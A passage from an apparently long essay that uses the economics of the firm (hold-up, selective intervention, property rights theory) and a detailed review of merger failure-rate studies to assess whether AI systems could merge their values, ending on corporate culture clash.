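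Suppose a supplier can spend 60 on moulds for parts that only one carmaker uses. The parts are worth 100 to the carmaker, and running the moulds costs nothing. The two agree on a price of 80, so each expects to gain 20. Once the moulds exist, the carmaker changes its design slightly. The contract doesn't cover the new part, so they have to renegotiate the price. Without a deal, the supplier could only sell the moulds for scrap, for 10. A deal is therefore worth 100 − 10 = 90 more than no deal. If they split that equally, the supplier gets 10 + 45 = 55, which is 5 less than it spent. A supplier that expects this won't make the moulds, and the two firms lose a joint gain of 40.

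Economists call this the hold-up problem. It disappears if the supplier has a good alternative. If another carmaker would pay 70 for the parts, the supplier gets 70 + 15 = 85 even after the contract breaks down. Common ownership also solves it, since an owner of both businesses compares a cost of 60 with a value of 100. When the design changes, a manager can order the new part without renegotiating the price.

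Williamson thought most business people do what they say most of the time, and that trouble comes from the rare disturbance with a lot of money at stake. But common ownership weakens incentives, because an independent supplier keeps whatever it saves and the manager of a division usually doesn't. So he predicted that companies would buy standard goods on the market, and bring a transaction in-house when it needs specialised investments and unforeseen events are likely to disrupt the contract.

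None of this depends on human psychology. An AI that rebuilt its factories to fit a partner's would be as exposed as a firm if their contract had gaps and the partner had different goals.

### Why a merged firm can't leave its parts alone

Hold-up gives firms a reason to merge, but it makes the limits of merging harder to explain. Suppose the carmaker buys the supplier, lets it carry on exactly as before, and steps in only when doing so brings a net gain. Williamson called this policy selective intervention. Under it, the merged company can never do worse than the two separate ones, and will sometimes do better. By the same argument, the carmaker should buy its next supplier, and the next, until one firm runs the whole economy. Since no such firm exists, Williamson looked for the step in the argument that fails.

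The policy needs four promises:

1. The buyer promises that the acquired business will keep its own earnings after costs, so that its manager has the same reason to work hard.
2. The acquired business promises to take good care of its equipment, which now belongs to the buyer.
3. The buyer promises to interfere only when this brings a net benefit.
4. The buyer promises to report that benefit honestly and share it as agreed.

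None of these promises enforces itself. The buyer now controls the accounts, and can raise the charge for depreciation or change internal prices until the division's earnings turn up somewhere else. Neglect of a machine comes to light late and is hard to prove. The buyer can also misreport the circumstances that were supposed to justify interfering. (Williamson added that a larger firm offers more room for internal politics.)

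Suppose a reorganisation would save a business 10 but require effort its manager values at 6. A manager who owned the business would keep the full 10 and do it. A division manager who expects head office to take half the saving would not, because the remaining 5 would not make up for the effort. The company then has to replace the lost incentive with supervision, which is expensive and works less well.

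The hearing-aid maker Oticon adopted a very flat organisation with little central control. According to *More on Selective Intervention*, an essay by an organisational economist who studied the company, selective intervention made this structure difficult to sustain.

Crémer traces the various solutions to the puzzle back to one change in how economists model contracts. In the older theory, one party writes the contract and then takes no further part, while in the newer theory that party stays involved and makes its own decisions. An owner who stays involved can't credibly promise never to use the powers of ownership.

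In Dai's proposal, a third AI replaces both original AIs and has no divisions with earnings of their own to protect. In principle, it could do anything the two would have done separately, so the argument for selective intervention works for it but not for companies. Either AI might still refuse to merge, as the paperclip and staple AIs did, if it expects too little for itself. The puzzle remains wherever the original agents survive inside the merged one. The members of Ngo's coalitions, for example, would need assurance that the other members won't use their decision rights against them.

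### Ownership as the right to decide

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart offered the first formal solution in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it to more people and more assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Both papers assume that contracts are incomplete, meaning they can't cover every situation that may arise. In a situation the contract doesn't cover, somebody still has to decide how to use an asset such as a factory. The right to make that decision is called a residual control right, and in this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it.

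*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act through a person's online account. The user holds the account, but the platform may control how software can operate it, which can determine how much the user's right to delegate is worth.

In this theory, the parties first settle who owns what. Each then invests in the relationship in ways that no contract can describe, such as learning how the other works. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds. They always reach a deal, but its terms depend on what each could earn by walking away. Ownership changes those potential earnings and so changes how much each side is willing to invest.

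In a simple example, a parts maker and a carmaker each run one plant, and each can make an investment that costs 7. The parts maker's investment adds 10 to their joint earnings. If they fail to agree, she still gets 6 of that if she owns her plant, and nothing if she doesn't. The carmaker's investment adds 12. Without an agreement, he gets 8 of that if he owns both plants, and nothing if he owns only his own. They split the gain from agreeing equally, so an investor receives what they would get without an agreement, plus half of the remaining earnings from the investment.

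| | Parts maker receives | Carmaker receives | Net gain from investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 6 + 2 = 8, so invests | 0 + 6 = 6, so doesn't | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Carmaker owns both plants | 0 + 5 = 5, so doesn't | 8 + 2 = 10, so invests | 12 − 7 = 5 |

Here the merger adds 2 in value. If the carmaker's investment added only 9, he would receive 8.5 as the owner of both plants and would still invest. But the net gain would be 2 instead of the 3 they get as separate owners, so the merger would destroy value. A merger can't strengthen the acquirer's incentive without weakening the target's, because both changes come from the same transfer of control.

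Crémer describes a 1990 critique of this account of mergers by the economist Michael Riordan, who thought integration means control of a firm's internal management, including its accounts. Suppose a company buys parts from a supplier and leases it the specialised machine that makes them. Grossman and Hart would call the two integrated because the buyer owns the machine, but Riordan wouldn't, because the supplier still runs itself. In Riordan's version, an owner can't credibly offer a manager a large reward for exceptional results, because the owner would rather manipulate the figures than pay.

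On either account, two agents remain after the merger. The target's manager still has separate interests and acts on them, and only the right to decide has moved. So the sceptic's first premise is wrong if an agent is something with goals of its own. In the theory, the main drawback of merging is that whoever gives up control has a weaker incentive, and this happens because the goals did not merge.

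A merged AI would avoid that problem, but the theory suggests that AIs would face another before they merge. Because the weights depend on each side's fallback, an AI that expects to merge next year has a reason to improve its fallback this year, for instance by arming, even if this adds nothing to what the merged agent can achieve.

### What tests of these theories support

In his 1991 Nobel lecture, Coase quoted two leading theorists who thought their field had very little evidence for how much theory it had. By 2006, according to Williamson, researchers had published more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics, and the results broadly supported it. Williamson founded the approach, so he is not a neutral judge, but he was relying on reviews by other researchers.

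A typical prediction is that companies make the things that need specialised investments themselves. For software, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) reports broad support for the prediction that companies develop highly specific applications in-house and buy generic ones. The pattern also depends on factors such as how mature the vendors are and how uncertain the technology is.

Such tests show where companies draw their boundaries, but they are much weaker evidence of whether mergers are profitable. An oil company may be right to want its own pipeline and still pay too much for one. The property rights theory is harder to test because it depends on what each side would earn if bargaining broke down, which outsiders seldom see.

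### A model in which AI favours the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the property rights theory to examine how powerful AI would affect ownership. It responds to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people who each know their own local circumstances.

The model has three parties, which we can picture as a headquarters and the managers of two cafés. Either headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns one. All three parties make investments that no contract can cover, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. The managers can't team up without headquarters.

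Two numbers drive the result:

- λ (lambda), the coordination multiplier, is how many times more an investment adds when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only one. It is at least 1, and 1 means that coordination brings no benefit.
- α (alpha), local autonomy, is the share of an investment's payoff that a manager who owns a café could get alone, compared with working with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

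Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership creates more value if λ > 1 + 3α.

The condition comes from comparing a manager's return on investing under central and local ownership. The Shapley value weights what the investment adds by 1/3 when all three parties work together, by 1/6 when the manager works with headquarters only, and by 1/2 when the manager works alone. The first term is the same whoever owns the cafés. Let v be what the investment adds when the manager and headquarters work together with just that manager's café. Under central ownership, headquarters brings both cafés, so the second term is λv/6, and the third is zero because a manager without a café can do nothing alone. Under local ownership, the second and third terms are v/6 and αv/2. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has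 a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold all three parties invest more.

Suppose v is 60 and λ is 2. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so the condition holds. A manager gets 20 from the last two parts under central ownership, compared with 10 + 6 = 16 as an owner. If α is 0.8, the threshold is 3.4, so the condition fails. The manager still gets 20 under central ownership but would get 10 + 24 = 34 as an owner. Even when the condition fails, central ownership can be better if what headquarters invests is valuable enough.

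The result reverses when managers can't pass on their local knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates, it can run only that manager's café, so owning the other adds nothing to its bargaining position. Headquarters then has the same incentive to invest under central or local ownership, but the managers lose their fallback if they don't own the cafés. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is.

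Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns local knowledge into something a company can store, copy and send. AI systems read old records, learn skills by watching experts, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than any executive could, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from sales data. Once the knowledge can move with the café, the first result applies again.

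Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N managers who are all alike and a headquarters that can handle K of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can handle only two cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all ten. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, which makes central ownership easier to justify.

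Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is suggestive at best. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of that rise happened before AI could do much, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local, for example where signals take too long to reach the centre.

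The model also compares owners, not goals. All three parties keep their own interests under both arrangements and still bargain at the end. The model's account of the role of knowledge does carry over to value merging. Dai's AIs hand all their information to the third AI, so the merger depends on all of it being transferable.

### Cheaper contracts as well as cheaper mergers

Other economists apply Coase's reasoning to AI and emphasise the opposite effect. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect markets to become much cheaper to use, because AI agents may soon be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them at very little cost. An agent can pursue many negotiations at once, and can start bargaining over a summer rental more than a year ahead, because it isn't using up anybody's time. They expect significant shifts in what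 companies make themselves and what they buy, along with new problems, such as employers receiving huge numbers of AI-written job applications. Their chapter deliberately leaves out superintelligence, so it applies better to the near future than to the agents in Dai's message.

*Going Headless?* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy the whole package because combining separate components cost too much. If agents can combine them, customers will pay only for the parts that remain hard to assemble. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) agrees that agents lower the cost of using markets, but points out that someone must also be accountable for the result, and accountability is harder to assign when several suppliers each did part of the work.

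*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes the most detailed case for smaller firms. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds tools for this kind of business. Twenty suppliers need 190 connections if each has to connect its systems to every other supplier's, but only 20 if they all connect to one shared standard. A company can then use many small specialists at a manageable cost, as long as checking their combined work doesn't become too expensive.

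Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same count to argue for centralisation, because a headquarters with one link to each unit also replaces the many links between units. This count supports having a hub, but it doesn't show that the hub has to own anything.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons to expect larger firms. They write that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People can share only some of what they know, and most dislike work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers might design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge or split. In that model, the economy jumps from many specialised firms to a few huge ones as AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one organisation and as different markets come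 to need similar capabilities.

Hadfield and Koh also see an obstacle to trade between AIs. Companies fill gaps in their contracts partly through informal understandings, which work well because either side can compensate the other with money. Developers typically train today's AI agents for narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served, and such an agent may have no use for money.

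Klein and Wieczorek concede that AI also reduces coordination costs inside companies, which on its own would make firms larger. Coase noted the same ambiguity in 1937. He wrote that the telephone would tend to make firms bigger because managers could direct work over greater distances, but he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. If the telephone lowered that cost more than it lowered the cost of organizing work inside the firm, firms would shrink.

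The footnote exposes a gap in Dai's argument, which accounts for a fall in the cost of merging but not in the cost of trading. Suppose two companies would lose 8 a year to transaction costs if they traded and 10 to agency costs if they merged, so they stay separate. For two AIs, the agency costs might fall to 1. The AIs should then merge if transaction costs stay at 8, but keep trading if those costs fall to 0.5. We can't tell from the theory which cost will fall further. If bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, the Coase theorem implies that separate owners who can pay each other would create as much wealth as a merged owner, so they would have no reason to merge.

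The techniques that would make a merger trustworthy could also help AIs to trade. If two AIs can build a successor together and check its goals, they can presumably build a simpler machine that only enforces a contract between them. That would solve much of the hold-up problem, since neither AI could reopen a price that the machine enforced. But the machine could enforce only the terms they had thought to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts to remain incomplete even between machines, partly because machines create new situations for a contract to cover. A merged agent could handle such situations by consulting its compromise utility function, so merging has its clearest advantage over trade where the future is hardest to describe in advance.

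## What counts as a failed merger, and how many fail

Published failure rates for corporate mergers run from about 3 per cent to 90 per cent. Much of the spread arises because researchers count different things as failure, such as a fall in the acquirer's share price, a drop in profit or a later sale of the target. Whether the sceptic's second premise, that corporate mergers often fail, is true can therefore depend on the definition used.

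### Overpaying and destroying value

An acquirer that overpays can lose on a merger that creates value. If it pays $13 billion for a target worth $10 billion on its own, and combining the companies saves $2 billion, the acquirer's owners lose $1 billion and the target's owners gain $3 billion. Anyone who looked only at the acquirer would call the deal a failure, even though the two groups of owners together gain $2 billion.

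An acquirer can also gain from a merger that destroys value. If integration disrupts the business and costs 1 instead of saving 2, the target is worth only 9 to the acquirer. But an owner who needs cash quickly may sell it for 8. The acquirer then gains 1, the seller loses 2, and the merger destroys 1 in value.

Competition between bidders also pushes the acquirer's gain towards zero. If a rival could make the same savings of 2, it would pay up to 12 for the target, so the winner has to pay about 12 and gains almost nothing. The same would be true if the savings were larger. Dessaint (2026), in *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns*, uses a related idea to explain why acquirers' average returns have hardly changed in four decades. After allowing for changes in which companies bid, the part of the return common to all bidders has risen by five percentage points since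 the 1980s, but a fall in the part specific to each bidder has offset the rise. Dessaint takes this as evidence that mergers now produce larger synergies (gains from combining), which are less often unique to one bidder. Acquirers' returns can therefore stay flat even as mergers become more valuable.

### Ways to measure the result

The quickest measure is the change in share prices when the companies announce the deal. Researchers take each company's return over a few days and subtract the return they would expect given how the whole market moved, which leaves the "abnormal return". The method covers both companies, since the target's shares still trade, and a few days leave little room for unrelated news. But it captures only what investors expect. Other studies follow the acquirer's shares for up to five years. By then investors have seen the merger's results, but the share price also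 reflects everything else that has happened to the company.

Company accounts are another source of evidence. *The Merger Mystery* (Meeks and Meeks, 2022) separates operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) from earnings (what remains for shareholders after interest and tax). A merger can raise earnings without improving the business, for instance by reducing the tax the companies pay. Operating profit excludes such effects, but it still rises if the merged company has fewer competitors and charges more. American airlines, for example, lost about $60 billion between 2000 and the 2008 crash. After four large mergers between 2008 and 2013, they had cut flights and raised prices. Their profits for 2009 to 2017 came to $75 billion, partly at passengers' expense.

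Researchers can avoid the problem with prices by measuring productivity, the output a company gets from its workers and equipment, in physical units. In Global Finance's *Avoiding The M&A Failure Trap*, Feng Gu, an accounting professor who has studied many acquisitions, said that the target's talented employees start to leave as soon as they hear of the deal. Layoffs follow, Gu said, and productivity per employee generally doesn't return to its old level.

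Some researchers look for signs that the acquirer has admitted failure, such as a later sale of the target or a write-down of goodwill, the part of the purchase price that exceeds the value of the target's separate assets. *Can Deal Failure Be Predicted* (Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2018) uses large write-downs to identify the deals that cost acquirers most. A write-down still measures only the acquirer's loss. If the target in the first example had assets worth 10, the acquirer would record goodwill of 3, find that the savings justify only 2 of it, and write off 1. The merger would look like a failure in the accounts despite its joint gain of 2.

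Researchers can also ask whether a merger met the managers' own goals. Managers announce some of these goals, such as higher sales or lower costs, but they are less likely to announce others, such as running a bigger company.

### One set of deals, three failure rates

In *Can Stock Markets Predict M&A Failure?*, Craninckx and Huyghebaert applied three measures to European deals that closed between 1997 and 2006. Their two samples covered 401 deals with publicly traded targets and 372 with private targets, though they lacked some data for some deals.

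| A deal failed if | Listed targets | Private targets |
|---|---|---|
| the acquirer's shares did worse than those of a similar company, up to two years after completion | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| the merged company's operating profit after two years was below a forecast based on both companies' earlier results and their industries | 38.4% | 31.4% |
| the acquirer had sold a majority of the target by May 2008 | 7.2% | 3.2% |

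The first two measures classified only 57.4 per cent of the listed deals the same way. Two unrelated measures with these failure rates would match on about half the deals by chance.

The 51.7 per cent failure rate is about what this measure would show if mergers had no effect, because roughly half of all acquirers would still fall behind the companies that researchers matched them with. The size of the gains and losses is more informative. Acquirers of listed companies ended up about 8 per cent behind on average, while acquirers of private companies were about 2 per cent ahead, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

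The resale figures probably understate failure, because some deals were less than two years old when Craninckx and Huyghebaert checked. Earlier American studies, which followed deals for longer, found that acquirers had sold up to half of their targets.

### The average of 93 studies

King, Dalton and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-analyses of Post-acquisition Performance*, combined the results of 93 studies. They expressed each result as a correlation between taking part in an acquisition and how well a company did. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. On announcement day, it was 0.70 for targets. For acquirers, it started slightly positive and then faded:

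| Time after the announcement | Correlation for acquirers |
|---|---|
| Same day | 0.09 |
| 1 to 5 days | 0.01 |
| 6 to 21 days | −0.02 |
| 22 to 180 days | −0.06 |
| 181 days to 3 years | −0.10 |
| More than 3 years | −0.07 |

The second and third figures are indistinguishable from zero. Results for profit measures were similar, with a correlation of −0.09 for return on assets after one year and 0.02 after three.

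These figures are correlations, not percentage returns. The 0.70 means that being a target is strongly associated with an unusually high one-day return, not that the shares rose by 70 per cent, and the −0.10 does not mean that acquirers lost a tenth of their value. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so making an acquisition accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in returns over that period. Acquisitions do harm acquirers' returns on average, but the effect is small compared with everything else that moves their shares.

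Targets disappear from the data after the first day because they soon stop existing as separate companies. The later figures therefore cover only acquirers and can't show whether the two companies together gained or lost.

The studies' results varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that some groups of mergers do well and others badly. King and colleagues tested four possible explanations: whether the acquirer was a conglomerate (a group of unrelated businesses), whether the two companies were in related businesses, whether the acquirer paid in cash or shares, and whether it had bought companies before. None explained the variation. They also pointed out that the alternatives to buying a company, such as alliances, licences and growth from within, often disappoint as well.

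Researchers have since made some progress in explaining the spread. *A Meta‐Analytic Integration of Acquisition Performance Prediction* (King, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found 16 factors that predict performance, including the acquirer's debt, the premium it paid and the sizes of both companies. But the effect of a factor often depended on how the underlying studies measured performance, so a manager who wants to know what makes mergers succeed has to choose a measure of success first.

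### Where "70 to 90 per cent" comes from

The best-known failure rate appeared in *The New M&A Playbook*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Christensen, Alton and colleagues. They opened by writing that "study after study" puts the rate between 70 and 90 per cent, but did not name any of those studies there or explain what counted as failure. The figure introduced their theory of why some acquisitions succeed and others don't, and was not a result of their research.

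The lower end of the range was already familiar. Meeks and Meeks quote the consultancy McKinsey, which wrote in 2010 that anyone who has researched mergers knows that roughly 70 per cent of them fail. Hanson, the economist who hoped that robots and humans would share the same law, quoted a similar claim in his blog post *Hard Facts*. It came from a management book that gave "70 percent or more" as one estimate and cited an analysis of 93 studies covering over 200,000 mergers.

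Those numbers match the figures from King and colleagues, who added up the number of companies in each study to get a total of 206,910. Many companies appear in several studies, so the total is not a count of separate mergers. An average correlation close to zero also can't support a failure rate of 70 per cent, because it doesn't measure how many deals failed.

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that even if most mergers fail, a few large successes could outweigh many small failures. The reverse can also happen. Meeks and Meeks describe a study by Moeller and colleagues (2005) of a four-year merger wave in the United States. Most of the acquisitions were profitable for the acquirers, but a small number of enormous losses outweighed those profits, and acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion overall. Their losses exceeded the targets' gains by $134 billion, so the two sides lost money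 jointly and value wasn't just transferred between them.

### A newer estimate near 70 per cent

Unlike the *Harvard Business Review* figure, a recent estimate in the same range rests on a large dataset. Lev and Gu (2024), in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here's why 70-75% fail*, judged acquisitions by aims such as faster sales growth, lower costs and a steady share price for the buyer. A CFA Institute (2024) review of their book lists the measures as trends in sales and gross margin, share performance and goodwill write-offs.

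Tests based on sales growth can count a successful merger as a failure. Suppose two retailers with combined sales of 100 and costs of 90 merge and close shops that compete with each other. Sales fall to 95 and costs to 80, so profit rises from 10 to 15. The merger would miss any target for sales growth, even though it made the retailers' owners richer.

A second difficulty is that a struggling company's sales might have fallen even further without the deal. Lev and Gu themselves describe chief executives who face slowing sales or a loss of market share and look for a big acquisition to rescue the company. A commenter on Hanson's post made the same point by comparing mergers to a desperate last throw in American football, which teams attempt when they are already losing.

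The review compares the 70 to 75 per cent failure rate for mergers with a 36 per cent rate for companies' internal projects, a figure from Wrike, which sells project management software. The comparison isn't useful because the two rates are based on different definitions of failure, since an internal project has no purchase price to write off and usually no share price of its own.

Lev and Gu also found that the failure rate has risen over time, which they call a reverse learning curve. They blame this partly on a revival of conglomerate deals, which now make up almost 40 per cent of acquisitions. By contrast, the consultancy Bain reports rising success rates, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *A Better Approach to Mergers and Acquisitions*.

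### What happened to the companies that were bought

Most studies can't measure the target's performance separately once it has joined the acquirer. David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer (1987) avoided this problem by using data on companies' separate lines of business, which the American government collected for a limited period. Meeks and Meeks summarise the results. Acquirers later sold about a third of the businesses they had bought, and the businesses they sold were on average making an operating loss in the year before the sale. Profitability also tended to fall in the businesses they kept. Executives who had initiated the deals often confirmed these results in interviews with Ravenscraft and Scherer.

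This is some of the most direct evidence against mergers, because it concerns how the acquired businesses performed and doesn't depend on whether the buyer overpaid. It doesn't prove that the mergers caused the decline, because if acquirers tend to buy businesses after unusually good years, profits would often have fallen back under the old owners too.

Henrik Cronqvist and Désirée-Jessica Pély studied larger deals over a longer period. They traced 1,365 acquisitions made between 1983 and 2010 by large American companies in the S&P 500 index (*M&A Breakups*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). Of these, 46 per cent ended in what they call a corporate divorce, usually because the acquirer sold the target or made it independent again. The average divorce came ten years after the deal.

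A merger that lasts ten years before it is undone is not obviously a failure. *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early* (Cronqvist and Pély, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes Unilever's purchase of the diet brand SlimFast as a good match that later events spoiled. Unilever paid $2.3 billion for SlimFast in 2000, when the purchase made strategic sense. Consumers later turned to other diets, and Unilever sold the brand for much less in 2014.

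They also compared the sale price with the original purchase price, adjusted for inflation or stock market returns. By this test, between 43 and 58 per cent of the divestitures lost value. If we apply those figures to the 46 per cent of acquisitions that were later divested, roughly 20 to 27 per cent of all the acquisitions ended in a sale at a loss. This comparison still leaves out any profit the business earned for its owner before the sale.

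Craninckx and Huyghebaert describe an older study, Kaplan and Weisbach (1992), that also found more sales than clear failures. It covered 271 large American acquisitions made between 1971 and 1982. Acquirers had sold about 44 per cent of them by the end of 1989, but only 13 per cent of the 271 ended in a clearly unsuccessful sale, meaning that the acquirer recorded a loss or the business press linked the sale to poor results.

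Counting resales can also miss failures, because managers are slow to undo their own decisions. Cronqvist and Pély found that the likelihood of a divestiture rises from 3.6 to 14 per cent when a new chief executive takes over. Only 17 per cent of the explanations for a sale cited poor performance or a mistake. The share of deals later divested has fallen, from 71 per cent of those made in the 1980s to 45 per cent in the 1990s and 28 per cent in the 2000s. Cronqvist and Pély suggest that acquirers may have become more careful, or less willing to admit failure. The later deals have also had less time to be divested.

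### Have acquirers done better since 2009?

In *Value creation from M&As*, Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos (2017) found that acquirers' returns improved sharply after the financial crisis. In deals worth at least $500 million, acquirers' shareholders gained an average of $62 million around the announcement. That was $325 million better than between 1990 and 2009, which implies an average loss of about $263 million in those years. Alexandridis and colleagues estimated the combined gain at more than $542 million in the typical deal and linked the improvement to better corporate governance among acquirers.

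Longer-run returns over much of the same period look worse. Amel-Zadeh and Meeks (2020), whose results Meeks and Meeks report, followed 4,450 American acquisitions worth over $100 million between 2002 and 2017. Over two years, acquirers earned 5.3 per cent less on average than similar companies that had made no acquisition, and they came out ahead in only three of the fifteen years. The studies cover different deals, so they don't directly contradict each other, but gains at the announcement reflect investors' forecasts, which may have been too optimistic.

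The most recent large study is *M&A Is Not a Coin Flip* (Sykes, Newman and colleagues, 2026), from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on mergers. It analysed nearly 1,300 deals from 2000 to 2025 in which both companies were listed and the target was worth more than $500 million. It measured the acquirer's shareholder return relative to a benchmark, from a week before the announcement until two years after completion. The median was close to zero, and outcomes ranged from roughly −33 to +33 per cent.

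Sykes and colleagues emphasise that the average rises to about 7 per cent once the worst fifth of deals is left out. Removing the worst fifth of any set of results raises the average, so this is less encouraging than it sounds. Their more useful finding is that deals are most likely to fall in the worst fifth when the acquirer is small or heavily indebted, or when the deal sharply reduces the acquirer's earnings per share. The study also includes deals that the companies announced and then cancelled, so it doesn't measure the effects of completed mergers alone.

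### What would have happened without the merger

To measure a merger's effect on a company, researchers in all these studies have to estimate how the same company would have fared without it, which economists call the counterfactual. They usually use the average company, or one of similar size and value, as a substitute. But companies choose when to merge, and they may differ from the substitute in ways that no database records. Suppose an acquirer's shares fall by 20 per cent over three years. If they would have fallen by 30 per cent without the merger, the merger helped. This could easily happen if managers know their shares are overpriced and use them to buy a company that is less overpriced.

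*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) uses a better substitute, the losing bidder in contests where at least two companies bid for the same target. Because the loser wanted the same company at the same time, its later performance gives an idea of how the winner would have done if it had lost. The American sample covers bids between 1985 and 2012 and contains 112 winners and 121 losers.

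The method depends on winners and losers having been alike before the contest. They had similar profitability and debt, and their share returns had moved closely together for three years. Over the three years after the contest, the winners fell 24 per cent behind the losers. In a separate international sample with less reliable data, the gap was about 14 per cent.

The standard methods would not have shown this. When Malmendier and colleagues applied them to the same winners, the announcement returns were slightly negative and the long-run abnormal returns slightly positive, and neither differed reliably from zero. The announcement returns also did not predict which winners would do worse. This makes them weaker evidence for both the good results reported for acquirers after 2009 and the bad results based on the same measure.

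Contested deals are unusual, however. A bidding war tends to raise the price, so its winner is especially likely to overpay, and Malmendier and colleagues make no claim about mergers in general. The 24 per cent also measures the loss to the winner's shareholders and leaves out what the target's owners received, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss went to those owners and how much value was destroyed. Lev and Gu cite a result of 20 to 25 per cent from contested acquisitions in support of their failure rate, but that result measures the gap between winners and losers, not how many mergers failed.

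### Studies that count both companies

Studies that combine the two companies' returns come closest to measuring the joint gain. Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford (2001), whose study Craninckx and Huyghebaert review, examined American mergers from 1990 to 1998. In the three days around the announcement, targets' shares gained about 16 per cent more than expected. Acquirers lost 1 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The combined return, weighted by company size, was a gain of 1.4 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

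Craninckx and Huyghebaert also found a small combined gain at announcement for the European deals with listed targets in their sample. But the acquirers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent over the following weeks, so investors may have changed their minds. The combined result can be heavily negative in some periods, as it was in the merger wave that Moeller and colleagues studied.

Evidence from profits is mixed but less negative than the headline failure rates. Healy, Palepu and Ruback (1992) found that the 50 largest American mergers between 1979 and 1984 improved the companies' cash flow relative to their industries. Ghosh (2001) examined 315 deals and found that the improvement disappeared after allowing for the companies' size and earlier performance. Powell and Stark (2005) made similar allowances for British mergers and still found a modest improvement. Gugler and colleagues (2003)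 found that, on average, mergers around the world raised profits over five years.

Meeks and Meeks criticize Healy and colleagues for dividing cash flow by the company's stock market value. If cash flow stays at 10 while market value falls from 100 to 80, the ratio rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent even though the business has not improved. This criticism is weaker against studies that divide by the book value of assets, as Craninckx and Huyghebaert say Powell and Stark did.

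Meeks and Meeks survey 55 studies, only 11 of which show clear gains for the acquirer. They leave out most of the studies that use the disputed ratio, a majority of which found improvements, and they acknowledge that their book concentrates on failure. When a study covers both companies, they classify it by the acquirer's result, so their count is a poor guide to the joint gain.

### What premise 2 can support

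The evidence supports the claim that acquirers' shareholders often do worse than they would have without the deal, and the best available comparison suggests a large loss when companies bid against each other for a target. A precise failure rate for mergers in general is harder to defend. "About half" is a reasonable estimate for large deals if failure means that the acquirer falls behind similar companies, but the figure would be nearly the same if mergers had no effect.

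The claim that most mergers leave the two companies worth less together has much less support. Investors have usually expected a small joint gain, and several studies of profits found one. But the acquired businesses that Ravenscraft and Scherer studied declined, and mergers around the turn of the century produced huge losses. A more careful claim would be that mergers carry a serious risk of destroying value, and that a minority of deals account for much of the damage.

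An acquirer that overpays makes a mistake about how to divide the gain from a merger. Two AIs could make a similar mistake by weighting their values in a way that leaves one of them worse off than it would have been alone, even though the merged agent achieves more than the two could separately. Better bargaining would prevent that loss. The sceptic's argument depends on cases where the combination itself works badly, and failure rates based on acquirers' returns don't separate those cases from ones where the buyer simply paid too much.

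## Culture clash: two sets of working conventions

Two companies can agree on a fair price and still combine badly because their employees do the same work in different ways. Managers and journalists usually call this a culture clash. "Culture" can mean the conventions people use to work together or the values they hold. The difference matters when mergers are used as evidence on whether AI systems could merge their values.

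### Conventions and values

Economists writing about corporate culture have mostly focused on conventions. Kenneth Arrow, in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), described culture as the codes an organisation develops to coordinate its work. A code depends on the organisation's history, so two equally efficient firms can develop very different codes. In a 1993 article, Crémer defined culture as knowledge that many of a firm's employees share but the general population lacks. In his model, a firm has to coordinate its response to outside events, and shared knowledge makes this easier because people spend less time explaining things to each other.

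David Kreps (1990) considered situations with several workable solutions, where the difficulty is getting everyone to pick the same one. Traffic can keep left or right, but drivers need to know which. Kreps saw a firm's cultural rules as "focal principles" that point everyone to the same solution without discussion.

A convention like this can work without being better than the alternatives, as long as everyone uses the same one. Writing the day before the month is no better than writing the month first, but a merged company that does both will miss deadlines.

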